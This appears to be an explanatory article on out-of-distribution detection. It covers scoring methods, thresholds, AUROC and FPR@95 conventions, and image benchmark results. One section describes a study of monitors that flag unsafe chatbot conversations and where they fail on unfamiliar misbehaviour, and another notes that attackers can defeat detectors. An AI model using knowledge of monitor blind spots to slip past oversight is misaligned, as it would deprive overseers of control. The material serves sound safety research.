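# Out-of-Distribution Detection: Flagging Inputs Beyond an AI System's Tested Regime

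## What does it mean for an input to lie outside what an AI system was tested on?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to notice, while an AI system is running, that an input differs from the inputs its developers used to build or test it. The system can then decline to answer, pass the case to a person or stop. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017. It gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene or object that was absent from its training data.

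Here, a distribution is the kinds of inputs a source produces and how often each kind occurs. The source might be one hospital's scanners or the people who type questions into a chatbot. A detector needs a reference set of examples that defines what counts as familiar. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the reference set, and in-distribution otherwise.

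The boundary can be hard to draw, because a scan from a new hospital may look exactly like one from the old. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors on images. It requires that, for any share below 100%, some region of possible inputs holds more than that share of the new distribution's probability and effectively none of the reference distribution's. Photographs of cars meet this definition when the reference is a collection of animal pictures, but patients from a new hospital don't meet it relative to the old hospital's patients, because the two groups overlap even if the mix of illnesses differs a great deal. The looser definition, which counts any change of source, includes the new hospital's patients.

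### Why a good test score does not travel

Developers of an ordinary classifier collect one pool of labelled examples, train on most of it and hold the rest back. The share of held-back examples that the classifier gets right is a sound estimate of how it will do on further examples from the same pool. With ten thousand held-back examples, the estimate is good to within a percentage point. But this score is an average in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the pool, so kinds that never occur there don't affect it. Two classifiers with identical test scores can therefore behave quite differently on pictures from another camera.

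Training also doesn't ensure that a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs. Training rewards only the features that separate the two animals, so an aeroplane that shares one of those features can be labelled a cat with high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits. It mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits, but when given random noise, it still picked a digit each time and gave its pick an average probability of 91%.

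Changes in the source of inputs are common. Li and colleagues list scans from a different hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent. Researchers sort such changes into two types. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when the cat-and-dog classifier is given a cartoon cat. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a category the system doesn't have, as when the same classifier is given the aeroplane and every answer it can give is wrong.

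Most work on detection concerns semantic shift. Researchers usually expect a system to handle covariate shift by itself; Zhang and colleagues, for example, say a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a developer may want the system to refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. This focus on semantic shift fits poorly with the idea of a tested regime, meaning the range of inputs and situations on which somebody has evaluated the system's behaviour. If a developer tested a classifier only on photographs, a cartoon cat lies outside the tested regime even if the classifier labels it correctly, because nobody knew beforehand that it would.

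Researchers call a novel input near-OOD if it closely resembles the reference set and far-OOD if it plainly does not. For a classifier of ten everyday categories, such as birds and trucks, a photograph of an apple or a bottle is near-OOD and a patch of plain texture is far-OOD.

### Familiar compared with what?

For a small image classifier, it hardly matters whether novelty is judged against the training data or the test data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the same ten categories, so an input that is novel relative to one set is novel relative to the other. For a language model the choice matters, because the training and test data differ and there are two sets of training data. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web (pre-training), then fine-tune it on a far smaller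 set of example conversations to teach it how to behave, and finally evaluate it on tasks they have picked. An input can be novel relative to any one of these sets and familiar relative to another.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how well monitors, programs that read a chatbot's conversations and flag the unsafe ones, detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. No one can guarantee that a model pre-trained on the web has never come across, say, an account of a chatbot lying. So they fine-tuned their monitors on conversations that left out certain kinds of misbehaviour and counted those kinds as novel, while conceding that some were not novel relative to the pre-training text. They argue that a monitor learns which behaviour is acceptable during fine-tuning. That is a judgement, though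 the monitors' much worse performance on the omitted kinds supports it.

The same study shows how much novelty detection depends on the reference set. The researchers machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was very probably familiar from pre-training because web text includes it. One monitor with a novelty detector, set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. After the researchers added twenty Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, the monitor flagged 7.6%.

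Image research has gone through a similar change. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, was trained on so much data that few everyday objects are new to it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that researchers who work with CLIP no longer define novelty by the training data. Instead, the user supplies a list of categories, and anything outside those categories is OOD.

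The evaluation data is the reference set that matters most for safety, and for a language model it is by far the narrowest. Feng and colleagues trained on about 619,000 conversations, while their ten test sets hold between 500 and roughly 2,200 each. A company's test suite is larger than these research test sets, but a commercial model's pre-training text exceeds their training set by a much greater factor. A test suite is also narrow because it covers only the tasks that someone thought of.

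An input can resemble an AI system's training data without resembling anything the system was tested on. Pre-training has probably covered both wills and Swahili, and fine-tuning may have covered wills in English, but quite possibly no evaluation has included a request to draft a will in Swahili. Conversely, a trick prompt that testers invented last month may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the testers have recorded the model's response, which may be bad. A detector that uses the training data as its reference set would flag the trick prompt but not the request for a will. This is the opposite of what someone needs if they want to know whether anybody has checked the system's behaviour on similar inputs.

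### Score, threshold, deferral

Nearly all detectors share one scheme, whatever the reference set. A procedure gives each input x a novelty score S(x), and a fixed threshold λ turns the score into a decision:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise proceed.

The score may measure how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers, or how far the input lies from the reference examples in the network's internal representation. Some papers score familiarity instead, and so flag inputs that score below the threshold rather than above it.

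The threshold has to be set using familiar inputs, because the novel ones are not yet available. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it. When the detector flags an input, the system can defer by handing the case to a person or another system, or it can take a fallback action chosen in advance to be safe. The car returns control to the driver. A chatbot's operator might block the reply or send the conversation to the developer for review.

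Two related tasks use many of the same methods as out-of-distribution detection. Anomaly detection looks for inputs that depart from a norm. These can include rare cases from the familiar source, so an anomaly need not mean that the source has changed. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, looks for a system's own likely errors, which can occur on familiar inputs and need not occur on novel ones. A deployed system faces novel inputs and its own errors at once, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes current metrics as still treating the two problems largely separately.

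### Measuring a detector

Suppose a food classifier receives ten photographs of dishes like those in its reference set and ten pictures of other things, such as selfies. A detector gives each picture a novelty score from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented, and each row lists them from lowest to highest.

| Picture | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
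| Familiar | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 33 | 41 | 62 |
| Novel | 14 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 58 | 66 | 71 | 80 | 88 | 95 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector flags one familiar picture, the one that scored 62, so the false alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs flagged) is 10%. It misses three novel pictures, which scored 14, 37 and 45, so the miss rate is 30% and recall, the share of novel inputs it catches, is 70%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At 30, the detector misses only one novel picture but raises three false alarms. At 65, it raises no false alarms but misses five novel pictures.

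Each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so researchers also summarize the scores across all thresholds in a single figure, usually AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The table allows 100 such pairs. The novel picture at 14 scores higher than three familiar ones, the one at 37 higher than eight, the next three higher than nine each, and the last five higher than all ten. The novel picture therefore scores higher in 88 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates 0.88 as good.

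The other common figure, FPR@95, is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, or a false alarm rate of 5%. With only ten familiar pictures, accepting nine would fall short of 95%, so the threshold must sit just above 62 to accept all ten. Five of the ten novel pictures also pass at that threshold, so the FPR@95 is 50%. A detector that ranks 88 pairs in 100 correctly can therefore miss half of the novel inputs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms low. AUROC does not show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

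In benchmark papers on OOD detection, a false positive is usually a novel input that the detector accepted as familiar. Newcomers are likely to misread the false positive rate (FPR) in these papers, because in medicine, or with a smoke alarm, a false positive is an alarm without a cause. The benchmark usage goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which counted familiar images as the "positive" class. That paper reports cutting the FPR from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image collections, meaning that the detector accepted far fewer novel images as familiar. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition.

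Other papers, including *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), count novel inputs as positive, so their figure is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of novel inputs. In the table above, catching all ten novel pictures means lowering the threshold to 14, which also flags seven familiar ones. The rate is then 70%, compared with 50% under the other convention, although the detector and scores are the same. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so. Feng and colleagues, writing about chatbots, use "false positive" to mean a false alarm. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

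All of these figures also leave out the base rate, the share of truly novel inputs among all those the system receives. The table has ten of each kind, but few real input streams are evenly split.

### What people want from a detector

People have hoped to use these alarms for two purposes, one of which is catching errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that returns confident wrong answers when it should refer difficult cases to a doctor. If mistakes cluster among unfamiliar inputs, flagging those inputs catches mistakes, and counting the errors on each side of the threshold shows whether it does. Even a detector that misses some errors is useful for this purpose, because it still catches others.

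The other hope is to cover situations that nobody tested. Feng and colleagues assume that the people who write safety training will always miss some inputs and some failures, and a novelty detector does not need a description of a failure to flag the circumstances in which it occurs. This use requires a better detector, because operators can rely on test results for every unflagged input only if the absence of a flag means that the input resembles something the developers evaluated. If the detector misses a novel input, operators will treat it like one that has been checked.

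## How does a detector decide that an input is unfamiliar?

Most novelty detectors for images take their score from the classifier whose inputs they check, and they differ mainly in which stage of its calculation they use. A neural network first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, usually hundreds of them. The output layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds the results to get one number for each category, the category's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of category c, its probability is

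p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the categories.

A toy classifier with only two features makes the scores easy to compare, because each picture becomes a point on a plane. Suppose it separates cats from dogs. The horizontal feature, x, differs between the two animals. The vertical feature, y, tracks something like the brightness of the background, which varies as much among the cats as among the dogs. The reference set has eight pictures:

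- cats at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2)
- dogs at (3, 0), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2)

The output layer computes a dog logit of 4x − 4 and a cat logit of −4x − 4. A new picture has coordinates (2, 6), directly above the dogs and far from all eight earlier pictures.

### Scores from the output layer

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, which uses only the largest of the probabilities:

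S(x) = 1 − max_c p_c.

This score, known as maximum softmax probability, assumes that a classifier spreads its probability more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the top probability alone is a poor measure of confidence, because the exponential function turns a modest gap between logits into near-certainty. But a detector only needs familiar inputs to get higher top probabilities than novel ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was confident on random noise but usually more confident on real digits, and the score ranked noise as more novel than a digit about 90% of the time.

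In the toy example, the new picture has a dog logit of 4 and a cat logit of −12, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9999999. A picture at (2, 0), the centre of the dog cluster, gets the same probability, so the detector lets the new picture through.

Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 7 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so a detector that uses them cannot tell whether the logits were large or small overall. Two other scores keep that information. The maximum logit score is S(x) = −max_c z_c. The energy score combines all the logits:

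S(x) = E(x) = −T · log Σ_c exp(z_c / T),

where T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Higher energy means a more novel input. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is almost exactly that logit with its sign reversed, so the two scores often agree. The invented logits below, for a classifier of cats, huskies and malamutes (two similar breeds of sled dog), show how they differ from softmax.

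| Picture | Logits (cat, husky, malamute) | Top probability | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, clear view | 1, 10, 3 | 0.999 | 10 | −10.0 |
| Husky that might be a malamute | 1, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 10 | −10.7 |
| Bicycle | −6, 3, −4 | 0.999 | 3 | −3.0 |

By top probability, the ambiguous husky is the most novel of the three inputs, and the bicycle is as familiar as the clear husky. The other two scores rate the bicycle as the most novel. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit because of cases like the ambiguous husky. When a classifier has a thousand categories, many of them look alike, so it often splits its probability between two or three on ordinary pictures.

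*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) focuses on unfamiliar inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence. In one example, the classifier's top probability was 1.0 for a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which was novel to it. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also shows why softmax hides this difference. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two differences partly cancel.

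Liu and colleagues also claim that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. The formula p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z turns energies into a probability density. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains, Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy ranks them by this density. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples because it pushes up the logit of the right answer. Training tends to do this but doesn't guarantee it, because a network could raise or lower all the logits of an input together, changing its energy by any amount without changing the softmax probabilities that training rewards.

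Both scores therefore rest on the empirical assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce weak logits. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) describes the maximum logit as a measure of how many attributes of the familiar categories an input contains. A bicycle has few attributes of a husky, so it fits the assumption, but an input that has the familiar attributes along with something new may not. In the toy example, the new picture has a top logit of 4 and an energy of −4, again the same as a picture at the centre of the dog cluster. The output layer gives brightness a weight of zero, so no score computed from the logits can detect that the brightness is extreme.

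### Scores from features

Detectors that use the features can register it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the features of each category form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, though different centres. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the features of the training examples in each category c to get its centre, μ_c.
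2. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the centres and how the features vary together.
3. For a new input with features h, measure the distance to each centre in units of that variation and keep the smallest.

The distance in the third step is the Mahalanobis distance, which the detection literature uses in squared form:

M_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), and S(x) = min_c M_c(x).

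When the features vary independently, as in the toy example, this means squaring the gap along each feature, dividing by that feature's variance and adding the results. The dog centre is (2, 0). Around the centres, the horizontal feature has a variance of 0.5 and the vertical feature a variance of 2. All eight reference pictures score 2. For example, the dog at (3, 0) scores 1²/0.5 and the one at (2, 2) scores 2²/2. The new picture scores 6²/2 = 18, nine times as much.

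Softmax missed the new picture because it depends only on the difference between the picture's distances to the two categories. Lee and colleagues pointed out that if the clouds are Gaussian with one shared shape, the probability that a point belongs to each category is exactly a softmax of logits like those of an ordinary output layer. (The logits in the toy example come from this calculation.) With equally common categories, the logarithm of the odds of dog against cat is half the difference between the two distances. The new picture is at distance 18 from the dogs and 50 from the cats, which gives 16. A picture at the dog centre is at distances 0 and 32, which also gives 16. The extra 18 from the vertical feature appears in both distances and cancels. It does affect the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance to the nearest category.

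Developers share one covariance matrix across categories partly for convenience. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), a developer cannot properly estimate a separate matrix for a category that has fewer examples than the network has features, whereas pooling the categories supplies many more examples. The developer can discard the training features after computing the centres and the matrix, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Lee and colleagues also nudged each input slightly towards its nearest category before scoring it, and combined scores from several layers of the network. Both refinements take more computation.

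The Mahalanobis score adds up gaps over every feature, which becomes a weakness when most features are irrelevant. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred everyday categories, as it received pictures from CIFAR-10. The novel pictures stood out in the 120 directions along which the features varied most. In all the remaining directions, familiar and novel pictures scored about the same, and the sum of those many small contributions swamped the difference. Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian cloud to all the training data, ignoring categories, and subtract the distance to it:

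S(x) = min_c [M_c(x) − M_0(x)].

This relative Mahalanobis distance compares how well the input fits a particular category with how well it fits "pictures in general". Directions in which the categories don't differ contribute about equally to both distances and cancel. Ren and colleagues checked this on simulated data in which novel points differed from familiar ones in a single feature. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the relative distance a perfect 1.0.

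Subtracting what the categories share can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, as the toy example shows. Over all eight pictures, the centre is (0, 0), the horizontal variance is 4.5 and the vertical variance is 2. The new picture's distance to this general cloud is 4/4.5 + 36/2, or 18.89, so its relative score is 18 − 18.89 = −0.89. The centre of the dog cluster also scores −0.89. The correction cancels the vertical feature, the only one in which the new picture was unusual. Ren and colleagues designed the method for near-OOD inputs and regard the plain distance as highly effective on far-OOD inputs. A developer choosing between the two therefore has to guess which kind of input will arrive. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses the same problem by adjusting the covariance matrix itself.

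Both distances assume Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test on real features and found that the clouds were not Gaussian. They proposed a score that assumes no particular shape. The developer runs the training examples through the network once, scales each list of features to length 1 and stores it. For a new input, the detector does the same and measures the distance to the k-th closest stored example:

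S(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖,

where h_(k) is that k-th neighbour. Using a neighbour further down the list, such as the 50th in their CIFAR-10 experiments, keeps one freak training example from making everything near it look familiar. The method assumes only that novel inputs land far from familiar ones in the feature space. That depends on the network, and Sun and colleagues got their best results after training it to pack each category's features tightly together.

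With k = 1 and no rescaling, the new picture in the toy example is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, the dog at (2, 2). No reference picture is more than 2.24 from its own nearest neighbour. The table compares all the scores so far, with signs chosen so that a higher score means a more novel picture. Each threshold is the highest score among the eight reference pictures.

| Score | Highest among the eight | New picture at (2, 6) | Flagged? |
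|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − top probability | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | No |
| Maximum logit | 0 | −4 | No |
| Energy | about 0 | −4 | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 18 | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 1.78 | −0.89 | No |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 2.24 | 4 | Yes |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can also disagree. Suppose the developer had collected dog pictures only in bright sun and at night, and they lie at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, −3) and (3, −3). A new picture taken at dusk lies at (2, 0), the exact average of the four. Its Mahalanobis distance to the dogs is therefore 0, the lowest possible, because a Gaussian cannot represent a gap in its middle. Yet its nearest neighbour is 3.16 away, while each stored picture has a neighbour at a distance of 2.

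Because logits and features miss different things, some researchers combine them. ViM (virtual-logit matching) is a well-known hybrid. It finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the training features and measures how much of a new input's features lies outside them, a length r. It multiplies r by a constant, α, chosen so that this quantity is on average as large as the top logit on the training data, and treats the result as the logit of an invisible extra category. The novelty score is the softmax probability of that category:

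S(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_c exp(z_c)).

The ViM score rises when the features have an unusual component or when the ordinary logits are weak. In the toy example, familiar inputs vary mainly in the horizontal direction, so r is the vertical distance from zero, which is 6 for the new picture and at most 2 for the familiar ones. ViM assumes that unfamiliar inputs differ in directions along which familiar inputs barely vary, so r does not rise for an input that is unusual only along the main directions.

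### Estimating how probable an input is

The scores so far depend on a classifier, which learned only to tell its categories apart. A more direct approach is to train a separate model on the reference set to estimate the probability density p(x) of any input, and to use S(x) = −log p(x) as the score. Such models need no category labels, and the approach seems natural because an input from elsewhere ought to be improbable.

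Li and colleagues object that a density model doesn't quite measure whether an input is more likely to have come from some other source. That depends on the ratio p_new(x) / p(x), and the model supplies only the denominator. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. A model that matches the familiar curve perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although 2 is typical of the new source and −2 is nearly impossible there. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far to the left gives larger numbers higher novelty scores and reaches 0.92, the highest possible here. The worse model scores higher because its error happens to favour the side the novel inputs come from, which nobody would know in advance.

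Li and colleagues add that density depends on the units of measurement. For instance, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which pictures count as improbable but leaves the ratio unchanged.

A detector can also use a generative model to rebuild the input and then score the error. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a detector called MoodCat in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of recent methods. MoodCat hides random parts of a picture and has a generative model fill them in to match the classifier's answer. If the classifier has labelled an aeroplane as a cat, the model would have to fill the gaps with parts of a cat, and the result should differ visibly from the original. Detection by rebuilding assumes that the generative model reconstructs familiar inputs well and all others badly.

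### Disagreement among several networks

Networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data tend to agree where the data settle the answer, and they may diverge elsewhere. An ensemble is a set of such networks, and its novelty score is the amount of disagreement among them. Li and colleagues give the usual decomposition, which uses entropy, H, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

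H(average of the predictions) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

Suppose an ensemble has two networks. If one gives a picture a 100% probability of showing a cat and the other a 100% probability of showing a dog, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement score, which is the difference, is 1 bit. If both networks predict 50–50, the average is the same, but each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. The score therefore separates pictures whose label the training data didn't determine from pictures that are ambiguous, which the top probability of a single network cannot do.

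Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is not always a reliable sign of novelty. Li and colleagues note that as the familiar data increase, the networks converge on one solution and disagree less on all inputs, including kinds that none of them was trained on. In their experiment with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single network. An ensemble also multiplies the computation required, because the developer must train every member and run them all on each input.

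### Training on sample outliers

Developers who can collect pictures outside their categories can teach the network what to do with them. In outlier exposure, the method that *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* introduced, the training loss has two parts:

L = [average loss on familiar examples] + α · [average loss on outliers, with "all categories equally likely" as the right answer].

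With ten categories, the second part is smallest when the network gives each a probability of 10%. The constant α sets the weight of this part relative to ordinary accuracy. After training, the detector uses the top probability as before, but the network has now been trained to give uncertain predictions.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. They added one penalty for familiar examples with energy above a chosen level, m_in, and another for outliers with energy below a second level, m_out, which opens a gap between the two groups. They took their outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing everything that also appeared in their familiar data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, derives the two levels from the energies that the classifier already gives to familiar and novel validation images.

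Alternatively, the developer can add a "none of these" category to the classifier. A cat-and-dog classifier then has a correct answer for an aeroplane, and the probability it assigns to the extra category serves as the novelty score.

Both approaches assume that the sample outliers resemble the novel inputs that will arrive later. Li and colleagues tested this assumption for the extra category. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none of these". The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra category. Outlier exposure also makes a network less accurate on altered versions of familiar pictures, because it trains the network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of pictures.

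### Comparing a picture with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP make it possible to build a detector without training a classifier at all. CLIP converts pictures and pieces of text into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a picture and a matching caption end up close together. The user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the detector computes the similarity s_c between the picture and each caption. A common score then treats the similarities as logits:

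S(x) = 1 − max_c [exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)],

where τ is another temperature. Suppose the captions are for dogs and cats and τ is 0.01. A dog picture with similarities of 0.28 and 0.20 gets a top probability of 0.9997. A bicycle with similarities of 0.18 and 0.17 gets 0.73, so it scores as much more novel. (The similarities are invented.)

This score resembles maximum softmax probability, and it fails in the same way when a novel object fits one caption much better than the others, as a wolf would fit "a photo of a dog". The user can reduce the problem by adding captions for things outside the list, which works like the extra category but uses words instead of sample pictures. Lu and colleagues divide methods of this kind by whether they use no familiar examples, a few, or a full training set. With no examples, the detector has only the category names for reference, so it cannot detect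 that a familiar kind of object looks unlike the pictures used to test the system.

### What the methods need, and how to set the threshold

A developer often can't choose freely among these scores. Someone who trained the model can use any of them, but someone who reaches a commercial model over the internet may see only its answers.

| Method | What it uses | Sample outliers | Extra computation |
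|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | No | Almost none |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | No | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | Features; training examples with category labels | No | One pass over the training data, then a distance to each category |
| Nearest neighbour | Features; stored features of the training examples | No | A search through the store for each input |
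| ViM | Features and logits; training examples without labels | No | One pass over the training data, then a projection for each input |
| Density model | Familiar examples without labels | No | Training and running a second model |
| Ensemble | Output probabilities of several networks | No | Training and running every network |
| Outlier exposure, extra category | Control over the classifier's training | Yes | Further training, then almost none |
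| Vision-language score | A pre-trained model and a list of category names | No | Running that model |

The nearest-neighbour search sounds expensive, but Sun and colleagues report that current software can search billions of stored images within milliseconds.

All of these methods set the threshold in the same way. The developer scores familiar examples held out from training, sorts the scores and picks the point that leaves the desired share above it. With 1,000 held-out pictures and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the general rule for nearest-neighbour distances, which is to use the distance at position n(1 − α) in the sorted list, where n is the number of reference examples and α is the false alarm rate. A different batch of 1,000 pictures would give a slightly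 different threshold, so the actual false alarm rate will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the target.

The examples need to be held out because a detector's scores on its own training data are too low. A stored picture is its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, and a category's centre lies closer to the pictures averaged to find it than to new ones. The thresholds in the toy example came from the same eight pictures that defined the clusters. With so few points, a ninth ordinary dog could easily have scored above 2.

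A threshold set this way controls only the false alarm rate, and the miss rate depends on which novel inputs arrive. Many methods also have settings that affect the miss rate, such as the number k, the weights on different layers or the temperature, and developers often tune these on examples of novel inputs. Lee and colleagues objected that such examples are often unavailable beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier studies used the same images for tuning and testing, which inflates the results. Their benchmark provides separate novel images for tuning, from categories that are not in the novel test images.

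## How reliable are detectors on images, and why do they fail?

Image detectors are good at flagging images that clearly differ from the reference set, but they miss many that resemble it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks.

### The benchmark record

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, OpenOOD v1.5, which covers nearly 40 methods. Its smallest reference set is CIFAR-10, and its largest is ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images show other everyday objects, and the far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD images show plants, textures and assorted objects.

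The table gives the AUROC of eight detectors. The only new one is ASH, which removes most of an image's feature values, adjusts the rest and then computes the energy score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
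| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH rates a far-OOD image as more unusual than a familiar one 96% of the time, but does so for a near-OOD image only 78% of the time. Training the classifier on distorted images raised the near-OOD figure to 82%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues recorded.

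The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet comes partly from how the test sets were sorted. ImageNet has a thousand diverse categories, so Zhang and colleagues could not easily judge which novel images were close to them in meaning. They instead sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, and labeled the harder ones near-OOD. The size of the gap is still informative. For CIFAR-10 they sorted by content, and the gap is much smaller.

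No method is best in every setting. ASH is the best of the eight on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The ranking also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with two transformers, a newer type of network, which classified about 81% of familiar pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the original network. Despite their higher accuracy, the transformers were not clearly better at detection, and ASH did much worse with them. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the same five test sets for Swin-T, one of those transformers. ASH's average AUROC was 0.45, which is worse than guessing, whereas its average with the original network works out at 0.89. A developer who chose the best method in the 2023 table and used it with a different classifier could have ended up with a useless detector.

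The newer paper's own method did best of the twelve it compared, with an average FPR@95 of 39% against 58% for maximum softmax probability. On SSB-hard, its FPR@95 was 70%. Zhang and colleagues treat novel pictures as the positive class, so if the newer paper follows their benchmark, these figures are false alarm rates when 95% of novel pictures are caught, and they can't be compared with miss rates.

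None of these tests includes an adversary. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors by manipulating the input.

### Harmless changes set off the alarm

The standard benchmark draws its familiar pictures from the same source as the training data. Familiar inputs vary more in practice, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, called full-spectrum detection. They added noisy or blurred pictures, pictures in other styles, and newly collected photographs, all from the thousand ImageNet categories, and counted them as familiar. They used the same novel pictures as before.

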